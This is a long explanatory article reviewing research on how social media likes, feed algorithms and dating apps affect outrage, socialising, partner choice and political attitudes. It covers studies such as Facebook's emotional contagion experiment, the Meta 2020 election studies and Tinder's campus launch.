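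These figures alone don't show that likes make people post more often. Someone on holiday may post more often because she has more to show, and get more likes because her pictures are better. The team ran an experiment in which 176 people could post memes whenever they wanted for 25 minutes. Halfway through, the researchers switched the number of likes from 0–9 per post to 10–19, or the other way round. Participants waited about 11% longer between posts when they received fewer likes. This is fair evidence that likes affect how often people post, though a 25-minute session can't show how long the effect lasts.

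None of this requires a change in taste, because someone who has always enjoyed approval will post more often when she expects more of it. Lindström and colleagues add that their data do not directly show whether heavy use is addictive.

### Likes for outrage

Likes may also change what people write. In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021) looked for this effect in 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 users. Half the users had tweeted about Brett Kavanaugh's confirmation to the US Supreme Court in 2018. The other half, who were less political, had tweeted about United Airlines forcibly removing a passenger from an overbooked plane.

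The researchers trained software to recognise moral outrage, which they defined as a reaction to a perceived moral wrong that combines emotions such as anger or disgust with blame or a wish to punish. The software classified 75% of human-labelled tweets correctly. The researchers then compared the outrage in each user's tweets on a given day with the likes and shares that the user's outraged tweets had received the day before. The researchers adjusted for how much each user tweeted, how many followers they had, how outraged they had been that week and how people responded to their other tweets.

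When the response to a user's outrage doubled, the user expressed 2–3% more outrage the next day. Brady and colleagues call this effect small but argue that it can add up over time and across a network. It may also level off, because outrage in both groups rose after a response that was better than the user's recent average, and a user who gets ten likes every day never gets a better response than usual. Users who had been tweeting for longer also reacted less to recent likes.

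Posts that express outrage tend to get more likes and shares. A study by Brady and others, described in *The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events*, found that each word with both moral and emotional content raised a tweet's expected retweets by about 20%. At that rate, three such words would raise them by about 73%.

The tweets also showed signs of norm learning. Users whose networks were more ideologically extreme expressed more outrage, even after the researchers adjusted for the users' own ideology. Likes made less difference in those networks, perhaps because users could already see what was normal. But outraged people may choose to follow extreme accounts, so the team then ran experiments.

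In the first, 120 people scrolled through 12 tweets from a network they had supposedly just joined. For some, nine of the tweets expressed outrage, and for the others none did. Each participant then chose 30 times between an outraged and a neutral tweet to share, and outraged tweets usually earned more likes. On the first choice, before any likes had arrived, people who had seen the outraged feed favoured the outraged tweet by odds of about five to one, while those who had seen the neutral feed favoured the neutral tweet by about 1.7 to one. Both groups chose outraged tweets more often as the likes came in, but the increase was smaller in the group that had seen the outraged feed.

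In the second experiment, also with 120 people, participants got more likes for tweets that matched the tone of their feed. People with a neutral feed learned to share neutral tweets, so people can learn restraint from likes as well as anger. The researchers had told participants to learn what the network preferred and offered them a possible bonus for getting likes. The experiments therefore show that people can learn what a group rewards, but they provide little evidence of how much people care about likes when there is no bonus.

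Other evidence suggests that news and personality matter too. Rasmussen and Petersen (2023) found in *The event-driven nature of online political hostility* that offline events drove every major shift in hostility on Twitter during the American election year of 2020, and drew in users who had not been prone to hostility. *Social media users experience more political hostility in less economically equal and less democratic societies*, a cross-country survey, reports that the same status-driven people are hostile online and face to face. If so, some online hostility comes from people who would be hostile anywhere, and likes may only add to it.

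### Reading more anger than the writer felt

People can also learn a false norm. Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2023), in *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks*, used software to find tweets on contentious American politics within minutes of posting. They messaged the people who posted them and asked them to rate, from 1 to 7, how outraged and how happy they had felt while writing. Other people then read the tweets and guessed the ratings. In three studies, readers rated the writers' outrage about 0.6 points higher than the writers did, but did not overestimate their happiness.

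Readers who used social media more to follow politics overestimated outrage more, although the correlation was only about 0.2. The researchers could not fully tell whether readers saw anger that wasn't there or authors wrote more angrily than they felt. Authors might also play down their anger when university researchers ask about it.

The team then built two feeds from these tweets. The people who wrote the tweets had reported equal outrage in both sets, but readers had greatly overestimated it in one set and judged it more accurately in the other. Among 600 people assigned to view one feed or the other, those who saw the feed of overestimated tweets rated the whole network's outrage at 5.8 out of 7, compared with 3.5 for the other feed. Their rating was also higher than the average for the same tweets read singly (5.3), which suggests that the angriest posts influenced their rating most.

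A further experiment with 1,200 people tested how this mistake affects people's views of a network. Those who saw the misleading feed thought that outraged posts were more acceptable in the network, and that its members were more extreme and disliked the opposing party more. The researchers had picked tweets that readers misjudge, so the experiment does not show how misleading an ordinary feed is.

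An ordinary feed can also mislead because a few people write much of what everyone reads. Iyer (2025), in *What a New Study Reveals About the 'Production-Consumption Gap' on Social Media*, notes that research has repeatedly found that a tiny minority of very active users produces most political content. Readers seem to mistake that minority for typical users. Lee, Neumann and colleagues (2025), in *Americans overestimate how many social media users post harmful content*, found large overestimates in three studies of 1,090 Americans. Hedrih (2026), in *Americans systematically overestimate how many social media users contribute to harmful online behaviour*, reports that participants thought 43% of Reddit users posted severely toxic comments and 47% of Facebook users shared false news. The true figures were between 3% and 8.5%.

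### Facebook's emotional contagion experiment

Facebook tested whether the emotional content of a feed affects what its readers write. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) describes an experiment on 689,003 users during one week in January 2012. For some users, the software hid a portion of friends' posts that contained a positive word, and for others it hid a portion of those that contained a negative word. Each such post had a 10% to 90% chance of being hidden when the user loaded the feed, but it stayed on the friend's own page. For control groups, the software hid a comparable number of posts at random.

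| Posts that Facebook hid | Positive words in users' own posts | Negative words in users' own posts |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | −0.1 percentage points | +0.04 percentage points |
| Negative | +0.06 percentage points | −0.07 percentage points |

The effects ranged from 0.001 to 0.02 standard deviations. Participants wrote about 200 words each that week, so the largest effect amounts to one fewer positive word for every five people. Only a very large experiment could distinguish that from chance. Kramer and colleagues argued in their paper that even the smallest effect would have altered hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day across Facebook. People who saw fewer positive posts also wrote 3.3% fewer words, a much more noticeable change.

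The term "emotional contagion" implies that feelings spread, but the experiment measured only the words in users' posts. Norm learning could produce the same pattern, since users who see fewer cheerful posts may decide that cheerfulness is less usual and tone down their own posts. Coviello, Sohn and colleagues (2014), in *Detecting Emotional Contagion in Massive Social Networks*, did not alter feeds, but their study has the same limitation. They found that rain changed the emotional content of people's Facebook posts and also affected posts by their friends in cities where it was not raining.

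The experiment caused an outcry because Facebook had not asked users whether they wanted to take part. According to the paper, all users had given informed consent by accepting the company's Data Use Policy when they joined. Cornell University, where two of the researchers were based, had decided that its ethics rules did not apply because Facebook ran the experiment for internal purposes. That July, in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, Verma defended the journal's decision to publish and agreed that a private company did not have to follow the federal rules on human research, but he was concerned that users may have had no proper chance to consent or opt out.

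*Facebook Tinkers With Users' Emotions in News Feed Experiment* (The New York Times, 2014) quotes a post in which Kramer, who worked at Facebook, defended the research. He said the team wanted to examine the common worry that friends' good news makes people feel left out. They were also concerned that friends' negativity might drive people away from Facebook, which mattered commercially as well as scientifically.

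The objection about consent applies beyond this experiment, since platforms routinely run A/B tests without asking each user. Hiding posts to see whether people's moods change is harder to defend as product improvement than an ordinary ranking test is, though the ranking test could affect mood more without anyone measuring it. Some researchers have since avoided altering feeds. Ferrara and Yang (2015), in *Measuring Emotional Contagion in Social Media*, only observed Twitter users, which makes cause harder to establish.

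### Angrier words and the same feelings

A man who used to write "I disagree with this ruling" might switch to "This ruling is a disgrace" because the second wording gets more likes, even though he is still only mildly annoyed. Software that measures outrage would detect a change in his posts, and his readers would notice it too.

A user who once wrote "I disagree" about a ruling might start calling it a "disgrace" without changing his opinion of it. If likes explain the new wording, social reinforcement has occurred. If he copied it from other people's posts, he learned a norm. Neither is persuasion, and his taste may not have changed either. Hiding the like counts and having him post to strangers for a few months would help show why he changed his wording. If he went back to "I disagree", he was writing for approval that he had always wanted. If he kept writing "disgrace", he may have formed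 a habit or come to enjoy the stronger language.

It is less clear whether the platform manipulated him. The feed may have spread his angrier posts because they brought more engagement, which served the company. But if he knows what he is doing and thinks the likes are worth it, the feed has not bypassed his judgement. Manipulation is more plausible if his language drifted over several years and an old post would surprise him.

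Even if he never becomes angrier, other people read "disgrace", assume that he is furious and conclude that fury is normal. Brady and colleagues raised the possibility that a platform could lead people to express more outrage than they feel, leaving others with a false belief about how outraged their peers are.

Other research suggests that feelings often do accompany the words. In *Twitter (X) use predicts substantial changes in well-being, polarization, sense of belonging and outrage*, the same people reported 0.19 standard deviations more outrage when they had used Twitter than when they had not. However, an infuriating news story could cause both the outrage and the visit. The man's words could produce real anger in others if, as the title of *Perceived Shared Condemnation Intensifies Punitive Moral Emotions* states, people feel more punitive when they believe that others condemn the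 offender too. By contrast, *Joining the gender war online* cites research suggesting that the way people perceive a group can affect their hostility towards it without first causing a strong emotion.

### Time online and time with friends

A larger charge is that online contact has replaced meeting in person. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey* (2026), Americans aged 15 and over spent an average of 35 minutes a day socialising and communicating in 2025, down from 41 in 2015. Over the same decade, time spent on games and leisure computer use, which includes social media, rose from 25 minutes to 37. *Americans of all ages are spending less time socializing* (Pandey, 2026) reports that time spent socialising fell from 45 minutes to 35 over 20 years, and from an hour to 35 minutes among people aged 15 to 24.

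The share of people who socialised on an average day fell from 38% in 2015 to 30% in 2025. Dividing the average minutes by these shares gives about 108 minutes in 2015 and 117 in 2025 for those who did. Average socialising time therefore fell because people had more days without any socialising, while the get-togethers that still happen seem to last as long as before.

These figures are an imperfect record of friendship because they do not separate friends from other company. They also count only a person's main activity at each moment, so dinner with friends counts as eating. If two friends move their daily chat from a park bench to Facebook, the survey records less socialising and more computer use, even though they talk just as much. The 2025 figures also lack interviews for six weeks in the autumn, when a government shutdown halted the survey.

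The substitution hypothesis is that time online replaces time with other people. News reports often treat it as established. Shannon (2026), in *Survey*, for example, writes that time once spent socialising "is now going toward screen time". Average computer use rose while average socialising fell, which is consistent with the hypothesis, but averages cannot show whether the people who used computers more were the ones who socialised less. Computer use also rose by twice as much as socialising fell, so at least half of the extra computer time must have come from something else.

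Causation could also run the other way, if people go online because their friends have moved away or are busy. The pandemic and working from home may also have contributed. In 2025, 35% of employed people did some or all of their work at home on the days they worked, which leaves fewer chances to go out with colleagues. About four of the ten minutes lost over 20 years had already been lost by 2015, before TikTok launched in the United States. A better way to test substitution would be to pay a random group to leave a platform and record what they do with the time.

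Some people in contact online could not easily meet in person, so their contact does not replace time together. A woman who emigrated can follow her sister's daily life from another continent. Patients who know nobody nearby with their illness can find others online. *Do Informational and Emotional Elements Differ between Online Psychological and Physiological Disease Communities in China?* cites research in which such groups provided emotional support, ways of coping and personal relationships, but it also warns that low moods often spread between members. Even outrage can be useful when it helps people with little power organise against a real wrong. The time-use survey puts a housebound patient's evening on social media with fellow patients in the same category as an evening alone with a video game.

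## Online dating and who meets whom

People who look for a partner online, like patients who look there for others with their illness, may only be using a new way to find something they already wanted. Online dating is therefore a useful case for separating a change in opportunity from a change in preference.

Suppose a woman wants a kind man who shares her religion and likes walking. In 1995 her friends might have known three single men who came close, while an app can show her three hundred in an evening. If she marries one of the three hundred, the app has affected whom she met and married, but it hasn't changed the kind of man she wanted.

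### How couples say they met

The best-known figures on how couples meet come from Rosenfeld, Thomas and Hausen (2019), in *Disintermediating your friends*. They wanted to know whether the internet would help friends and family introduce couples or replace them in that role. Research on the telephone suggested it would help, since most people used the telephone to call people they already knew. Facebook could likewise have made it easier to introduce one friend to another.

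The team used two national surveys of American adults, from 2009 and 2017, with different respondents in each. Both asked people to describe in writing how they met their partner, and about 5,500 people with a partner of the other sex answered. The researchers coded every way of meeting that an answer mentioned, so an introduction by a friend on Facebook counted as both "online" and "through friends". To check that the coding had stayed consistent, the 2017 coder recoded 569 of the 2009 answers. On a scale where 0 is agreement by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement between the two rounds of coding was 0.98 for meeting online and 0.89 for meeting through friends.

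| How heterosexual couples met | Met in 1995 | Met in 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Online | 2% | 39% |
| Through friends | 33% | 20% |
| In a bar or restaurant | 19% | 27% |
| Through or as co-workers | 19% | 11% |
| Through family | 15% | 7% |
| At primary or secondary school | 10% | 5% |
| Through or as neighbours | 8% | 3% |
| In church | 7% | 4% |

Meeting online overtook meeting through friends in about 2013. The apparent rise in couples meeting at bars and restaurants was due entirely to couples who had found each other online and went there for their first date. Among same-sex couples who met in 2017, about 65% met online, about the same share as in the 2009 survey.

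Among heterosexual couples who met online, a friend or other third person had brought together 11.2% in the 2009 survey and only 3.7% in the 2017 one. Nearly nine in ten of these couples in the later survey had been complete strangers.

The growth of online meeting coincided with changes in technology. Online meeting took off after graphical web browsers appeared around 1995, levelled off at about 22% between 2005 and 2009, and rose again as smartphones spread. Phone apps account for at least half of the growth from 2010 to 2017. But introductions by family, neighbours and churches had been declining since 1940, so the internet cannot have started that decline.

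The share of couples who met through friends can also fall without friends introducing fewer couples. Of every 100 couples who met in 1995, 33 met through friends and two met online. If the internet had added 63 couples who would never have met otherwise, the friends' share would have fallen to 20% and the online share would have risen to 40%, almost exactly as in the table. But the number of new couples a year would then have grown by 63%, roughly twice as much as the adult population, so the internet has probably replaced some introductions by friends, though the table alone can't show how many.

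Faulty memory is less of a concern. Rosenfeld and colleagues compared the two surveys' accounts of the same years and found that, as time passes, people tend to forget that a friend helped them meet. So the surveys undercount meetings through friends among couples who met longer ago, and the true decline may be steeper than the measured one.

### Is it really 40%?

According to *How Couples Meet and Stay Together 2017* (Rosenfeld, Thomas and Hausen, 2023), 2,107 of the 3,510 people surveyed in 2017 took part again in autumn 2020, and 1,722 did in spring 2022. In *The Impact of Dating Apps on Young Adults*, Büyükeren, Makarin and Xiong (2026) added these follow-up surveys to the earlier data and estimated that over 40% of heterosexual couples were meeting online by 2021.

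But very few of those respondents had met a partner recently. A pseudonymous blogger, nuancepill, broke the figures down by year and counted only 60 heterosexual couples who met in 2017, so chance could move a figure of 39% by about 12 points either way. The online share was 23–24% in the next two years, 66% in 2020 and 58% in 2021, but the last two figures together are based on fewer than 40 people.

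Those years included the pandemic. Rosenfeld (2025) found in *Singleness and The Pandemic Dating Recession* that the share of American adults who were single rose from 18.9% in 2017 to 24.3% in 2022, mostly because people had trouble starting new relationships. With bars closed, the share of new couples who met online could have risen even if their number did not.

Other surveys give lower figures. In nuancepill's analysis of an American survey from August 2022, 26% of people who had met their partner in the past year did so through a dating site or app, as did 30% of those who had met one to three years earlier. These figures leave out couples who met elsewhere online, such as on Facebook. Global Dating Insights' *Dating Apps Account for Over a Quarter of U.S. Marriages in 2025* cites a wedding company's survey in which about 27% of couples had met on a site or app. Global Dating Insights'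 *YouGov* (2026) summarises a YouGov survey of Britain from July 2026, in which work and mutual friends were still the most common ways to meet a partner. Apps accounted for about 11% of current or most recent relationships, including those that began before apps existed, and for about a fifth among people in their thirties.

The rise since 1995 in the share of couples who met online is well established because it is based on thousands of couples across those years. The share for any one recent year is uncertain, and a quarter is about as plausible as 40%.

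Use of the apps has also stopped climbing. The polling firm SSRS (2026) found in January that 37% of American adults had ever used a dating site or app, the same share as in 2024. Among adults under 30, the figure was 51%, compared with 65% in SSRS (2025). The share of an age group that has *ever* used the apps can hardly fall that far in a year, so much of the difference is probably due to who answered each survey.

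### Ranking people who also choose

On a dating app, the person recommended has to be interested in the user too, which Rosenfeld and colleagues call a harder, two-way version of the problem that Netflix solves with films. On Tinder, users swipe right on profiles they like and left on the others, and two people can exchange messages only if both have swiped right.

An app that wants to produce matches can estimate both decisions and, if they are roughly independent, multiply them:

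chance of a match = chance that she likes him × chance that he likes her.

Suppose a woman has an 80% chance of liking Adam and a 40% chance of liking Ben, while Adam has a 5% chance of liking her and Ben has a 40% chance. Her chance of matching is 4% with Adam and 16% with Ben. Software that ranked people only by her predicted response, as a feed ranks posts, would put Adam first.

Some apps have also scored how sought-after each user is. In 2016 Tinder's chief executive, Sean Rad, acknowledged an internal rating named after Elo, the system for ranking chess players. A chess player gains more points by beating a strong opponent than a weak one, and similarly, a like counts for more when it comes from someone whom many others like. The software can then show people to others with similar scores. Tinder said in 2019 that it no longer relied on this rating. In 2018 Hinge, which like Tinder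 belongs to Match Group, introduced a daily suggestion that uses the Gale–Shapley algorithm. This algorithm pairs people so that no two of them would both prefer each other to the partners they were given.

Promoting what is already popular does more harm on a dating app than in a music chart. If an app shows well-liked profiles more often, they collect still more likes, as the leading songs did in the Music Lab experiment. But a million people can listen to a hit song at once, while a man with 500 matches can go on perhaps two dates a week. Most of the women who matched with him gave their attention to someone who will never write back, while men further down the list went unseen.

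People also pursue partners more desirable than themselves without any help from the software. *Aspirational Pursuit of Mates in Online Dating Markets* (Elizabeth Bruch and Mark Newman, 2018) examines messages between heterosexual users of a dating site in New York, Boston, Chicago and Seattle. Bruch and Newman scored desirability by how many first messages a person received and how desirable the senders were. Both men and women wrote, on average, to people about 25% more desirable than themselves, and a reply became less likely as the gap grew. The messages show what people want when they can choose from across a city, but not whether the site made them more ambitious, because there is no comparable record of whom the same people would have approached in person.

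Dating app users know that software ranks them, but not how. In *Meeting partners online is related to lower relationship satisfaction and love*, Kowal, Sorokowski and colleagues cite research in which people responded by experimenting with photos, prompts and swiping patterns to become more visible, much as creators do with feeds. The ranking changed their behaviour, which can happen without changing their idea of a good partner.

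### When a good match ends a subscription

Feeds earn money from advertisers, whereas Tinder and Hinge rely largely on users who pay for extra features, such as unlimited swipes or a $3.99 "rose" to send to one of Hinge's most sought-after profiles. A couple who meet on the app and stay together no longer need it, so the company can lose two customers when a match succeeds.

A dating company can lose revenue when its matches succeed, but the size of this conflict of interest depends on how many people would otherwise have quit in frustration and how many new customers each success brings in. Suppose that each month 5% of subscribers leave because they have found someone and another 5% leave because they are fed up. The average subscription then lasts 1/(0.05 + 0.05) = 10 months. If better matching raised the first figure to 10% and left the second unchanged, the average would fall to 6.7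 months, and the company would need 50% more new subscribers to earn the same. If better matching also cut the second figure to 1%, the average would be 9.1 months, and a few recommendations from happy couples could make up the difference. A team that judged its A/B tests by retention alone would miss the customers gained through those recommendations.

On Valentine's Day 2024, six users filed a proposed class action against Match Group in federal court in California. They claimed that the company deliberately makes its apps addictive and that its business model depends on "the monopolization of users' attention" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Addicted to swiping right?*, 2024). Their lawyers said game-like features trap people in a loop of paying to play. Match Group called the suit ridiculous, said it had "zero merit" (Michigan Public, 2024), and denied that its business model rests on advertising.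 It also said that countless users had begun relationships and then deleted the apps (Top Class Actions, 2024).

No judge weighed these claims, because the court sent the dispute to private arbitration in 2024. Match Group had argued that the plaintiffs agreed to arbitration when they accepted the terms of use. The case was over by December 2025, according to MLex's *Match Group addictive design litigation terminated in US following arbitration ruling* (2025).

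In the SSRS poll, half of those who had ever used a dating site or app had been in a committed relationship with someone they met there, so the apps do not keep everyone single. A third said the effect on their dating lives had been mostly positive, a fifth said mostly negative and the rest said neither. These figures do not show whether people would have found partners sooner on an app whose owner had no financial interest in keeping them as users. Only a comparison of ranking rules that counted couples formed rather than subscriptions could show that, and the companies are the ones in a position to run it.

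### Tinder arrives on campus

The strongest evidence on how a dating app affects people's love lives comes from how Tinder recruited its first users. The company promoted the app through fraternities and sororities, the social clubs at many American colleges. Its representatives gave presentations at sorority meetings, and guests had to download the app to get into some fraternity parties. At Tufts University, one representative estimated that 80% of fraternity and sorority members used Tinder in 2013, compared with 40% of undergraduates overall.

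Büyükeren and colleagues treated this head start as a natural experiment. They used health surveys of about 1.1 million students at some 500 colleges from 2008 to 2019 to measure how club members' answers changed after Tinder's full launch in summer 2013, then subtracted the change among other students at the same colleges. The subtraction removes the constant differences between club members and their classmates, as well as the effects of anything that influenced a whole campus equally.

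After the launch, club members averaged 0.22 more sexual partners a year than expected from the comparison, and were 3.1 percentage points more likely to have had sex in the past year. These effects are small (0.07 to 0.08 standard deviations), but like intention-to-treat effects, they are averages that include members who never installed the app. Using the Tufts estimate, the researchers estimate that adopting Tinder increased the number of partners by 0.19 standard deviations, but warn that this relies on one person's rough figure.

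Members were no more likely than before to be living with a partner, and they reported neither more nor fewer relationship problems. Sexual activity became more unequal, especially among men, as a few had many partners. Reports of sexual assault rose by 2 percentage points, from an average of 8.7%. Chlamydia diagnoses rose by 0.6 points, from 1.3%, though extra testing may explain some of that increase. Mental health improved slightly, by 0.03 standard deviations, mainly among women and among students who had not reported an assault.

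Most of this looks like a change in opportunity. The effect on sexual activity was larger for students in their first years, who knew fewer people, and at bigger colleges, where finding someone is harder without an app. Students who already wanted more partners could now find them more easily. Seeing classmates on Tinder may also have persuaded students that casual sex was usual. The surveys recorded what students did but not what they wanted, so a change in taste is possible but unproven. Selection bias is less of a concern than in most studies of dating apps, because the comparison is not between people who chose Tinder and people who didn't.

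### Couples who would not have met

Friends and relatives tend to know people like themselves, so the partners they introduce tend to be alike. Several studies, including one by Reuben Thomas, have found that couples who met online are less alike in education, ethnicity and religion than couples who met offline. A wider choice of partners would explain this without any change in preferences, because people who never minded a partner's religion can date outside their own only if they meet people of other religions. Selection could also explain it, if people are more likely to look online when they are already open to partners unlike themselves, or when their families object to such partners. To show that the internet had changed what people want, researchers would need to record people's preferences before they started dating online.

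The evidence on how happy these couples are is mixed. Kowal and colleagues surveyed 6,646 partnered people in 50 countries and, among those whose relationships began in 2010 or later, compared people who had met their partners online with people who had met offline. On a scale from 1 to 5, the offline group rated their satisfaction at 4.28 and the online group at 4.20, after adjustment for age, sex, social status and relationship length. The offline group also reported slightly more intimacy, passion and commitment.

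The paper reports a satisfaction gap of 0.43 standard deviations, which is hard to reconcile with a difference of 0.08 points. Whole-number answers that average about 4.2 must have a standard deviation of at least 0.4 points, so 0.08 points can be at most 0.2 standard deviations. The paper's regression results put the gap closer to 0.09 standard deviations.

The way the couples met may not explain even this small gap. The survey questioned each person only once, and people who look for partners online may already differ in self-esteem, personality or success in relationships. It also offered only two categories, meeting online or "in a traditional way", which groups a marriage that began on a religious forum with a month-old Tinder romance. Earlier studies disagree. A study of 19,131 Americans who married between 2005 and 2012 found slightly happier marriages and fewer divorces among couples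 who had met online, while Rosenfeld and colleagues found that the way couples met affected neither the quality of the relationship nor the chance of a break-up.

Kowal's team suggest that people used to endless profiles may keep wondering about alternatives after they settle down. That would be a lasting effect, and closer to a change in what people want than anything else in this literature. Finding out whether it happens would take a study that followed the same people from before they started online dating.

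### What friends knew and what software knows

A friend who introduces two people usually knows both and can vouch for them. She may know that the man is kind to his family or that he drinks heavily, which his profile probably wouldn't mention. He also has a reason to behave well, since the friend will hear about it if he doesn't. If the two become a couple, they already have people who wish them well. Kowal's team cites research finding that couples who meet online often get less support from friends and family.

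Apps do little of this vetting. In the SSRS poll, 55% of women and 30% of men thought it unsafe to meet someone from a dating site or app in person, though only 15% of current users agreed. In 2025 a shareholder sued Match Group's directors after journalists investigated the company and accused it of keeping quiet about rapes connected with its apps (Fortune, 2025). The suit contains allegations, not findings. Still, a company with millions of users has taken over a job that friends used to do for a few people they knew.

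Introductions through friends and family had limits too. A mother may know of twenty single people, and her information may be out of date, while a dating site can keep current records on ten million. A user can look for a partner without telling her family, and if a stranger sends her something obscene, she can block him before they ever meet. She can't so easily avoid a friend's friend after a bad date. Thomas told Quartz that finding a partner used to be something people did with their community and is now "an individual quest". But some people had never got much help from their community. A gay man in a small town, for example, might have friends who would gladly introduce him to someone but don't know anyone to suggest. By 2009, the year Grindr brought dating for gay men to the phone, same-sex couples were already meeting online at about the same rate as in 2017.

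## Feed algorithms and political attitudes

An effect is persistent if it remains after its cause has gone. For example, many couples who meet on a dating app stay together after deleting it.

Most experiments on feeds and politics have taken something away, which makes lasting effects hard to detect. If a ranking algorithm has already influenced someone's opinions, switching it off for a few weeks may change nothing, so finding no change does not show that the algorithm had no effect. A more direct test is to switch it on for people who have not been using it.

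### Five experiments on Facebook and Instagram

During the 2020 US presidential election, Meta worked with outside academics on a series of studies. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) summarises most of them. In five experiments, the researchers changed what consenting American users saw or paid them to leave the platform.

| Change | Facebook users | Instagram users | Length |
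|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological feed | about 23,000 | about 21,000 | 3 months |
| No reshared posts | about 23,000 | – | 3 months |
| Fewer posts from like-minded sources | 23,377 | – | 3 months |
| No political ads | 36,906 | 25,925 | 6 weeks |
| Account deactivated | 19,857 | 15,585 | 6 weeks |

The researchers were especially interested in affective polarisation, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the opposing one. They found no effect on polarisation distinguishable from chance in any of the five experiments, after correcting for the number of outcomes tested.

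The chronological feed did change people's behavior and what they saw. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) found in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* that users who received it spent much less time on both platforms. On Facebook, according to Iyer, the share of content from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds, while the share of uncivil content fell by almost half. The first change might inflame people and the second might calm them, so their effects could have partly cancelled out. Participants also spent more time on TikTok and YouTube, whose algorithms the experiment did not change.

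Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023) reports that when reshared posts were removed, users saw much less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources, and knew less about current events. The removed posts included more content from trustworthy sources than from untrustworthy ones.

The third experiment tested the common belief that "echo chambers", where people hear mainly from their own side, drive Americans apart. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) found in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* that the median American user got 50% of what she saw on Facebook from friends, pages and groups that shared her political leaning, and 15% from those on the other side. About a fifth of users got more than three-quarters from their own side.

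Nyhan's team then pushed posts from like-minded sources down participants' feeds, whether or not they were about politics. The average participant saw 92 such posts a day, compared with 143 in the control group. The share of posts from the other side rose from 21% to 28%, but the share from sources with no clear leaning rose more. Participants became more likely to react to the like-minded posts they still saw. Only about 7% of the posts in a typical Facebook feed concerned politics. If the same was true of the 51 like-minded posts a day that participants no longer saw, only three or four of them were political.

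Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues found in *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* that removing political ads had no detectable effect on turnout, campaign contributions or opinions of the candidates. Most presidential ads went to the party's own supporters, and the most common kind asked for money, so many were not meant to change anyone's mind.

In the deactivation experiment, researchers paid about a quarter of the participants $150 to stay off Facebook or Instagram for six weeks, and the rest $25 to stay off for one week. Affective polarisation fell by 0.03 standard deviations on each platform. The Facebook result was just significant by itself, but not after correction for the number of outcomes. People who left Facebook also scored 0.10 standard deviations lower on news knowledge. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being* found a similar loss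 of knowledge in an experiment during the 2022 French presidential election.

In an older deactivation experiment, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues paid people to leave Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. An index of polarisation fell by 0.16 s.d., which seems to be a larger political effect, but much of the fall came from a question about how often people had seen news that helped them understand each party's point of view. Leaving Facebook changes the news people see almost by definition. Participants' feelings towards the two parties did not change significantly.

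Meta paid for the 2020 research, and its employees helped carry it out. The academics took no pay from the company for this work, had the final say over the analysis and the text, and published their plans in advance. Michael Wagner, a professor whom the project appointed to observe the collaboration, judged the studies rigorous but said Meta had set the agenda in ways that reduced the researchers' independence.

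### How small an effect could they have missed?

A null result (no detectable effect) rules out large effects but not small ones. Nyhan and colleagues could rule out effects larger than 0.12 standard deviations (s.d.) on all eight of their main measures, and seven of their eight estimates were within 0.03 s.d. of zero. For affective polarisation, their experiment could reliably detect effects as small as about 0.02 s.d.

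That is very precise for an experiment, but national politics changes slowly. Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro estimate that affective polarisation in the United States rose by about 1.1 s.d. between 1978 and 2020, an average of 0.026 s.d. a year, or about 0.006 s.d. in three months. Suppose Facebook caused the whole rise, and the experiment completely stopped it for the people whose feeds changed. After three months they would differ from the control group by 0.006 s.d., about a third of the smallest effect Nyhan's team could detect.

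The experiments are therefore strong evidence that these changes to a feed do not make people much less partisan within weeks, but they provide little evidence about effects that build up over years. Facebook cannot have caused the whole rise in partisanship, which began decades before the company existed.

There are also ordinary reasons to expect small effects. People get political information from television, friends and many other places, and even a good argument rarely changes a voter's mind in the last weeks of a presidential campaign. *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions* connects such findings to a long tradition of "minimal effects" in media research.

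### Facebook's emergency ranking changes

Facebook altered its algorithm while the experiments were running. Around the election, it introduced emergency "break the glass" measures to slow the spread of false and inflammatory posts. According to Iyer, another study from the project found that views of the most widely reshared misinformation fell almost to zero in the two weeks before the vote.

In a 2024 letter to *Science*, Bagchi and colleagues objected that Guess's team had compared the chronological feed with a version of the algorithmic feed that contained unusually little untrustworthy content. The chronological feed contained more untrustworthy content than the algorithmic feed in the experiment, but it might not have if the algorithmic feed had used Facebook's normal ranking.

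The objection also weakens the results on attitudes. If Facebook had already removed much of the material that might polarise people, switching them to a chronological feed could not protect them from that material. The comparison between the two groups is still fair, because both used Facebook during the same weeks. But it measures the effect of an algorithm that Facebook used only temporarily, so the experiment can't show what the usual one would have done.

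The emergency measures are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because switching off X's algorithm in the summer of 2023 did not change people's attitudes either.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Gauthier and colleagues did not need X's cooperation for their experiment, because users could switch between the default algorithmic feed and the chronological feed themselves. Of the 4,965 participants, 3,759 were using the algorithmic feed before the experiment and 1,206 were using the chronological feed. The researchers randomly assigned about half of each group to switch feeds and the rest to stay, so each comparison is between people who started on the same feed.

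After seven weeks, participants ranked policy issues by importance and answered questions about the criminal investigations into Donald Trump and the war in Ukraine. The table shows the effects of switching, in standard deviations. For the first four outcomes, a positive number indicates a conservative shift.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| All policy and news attitudes | 0.12 | 0.02 |
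| Conservative policy priorities | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Trump investigations unacceptable | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on Ukraine | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The first four effects of switching the algorithm on are statistically significant, but none of the effects of switching it off is. For all policy and news attitudes together, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of switching it on runs from 0.04 to 0.21. Of the people who switched to the algorithmic feed, 25% called the Trump investigations unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The shares without a positive view of the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, were 41% and 33%.

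If switching the algorithm off reversed the effect of switching it on, the top right-hand figure would be about −0.12. The actual figure comes from the larger group, so it is the more precise estimate, and a reversal of that size is very unlikely.

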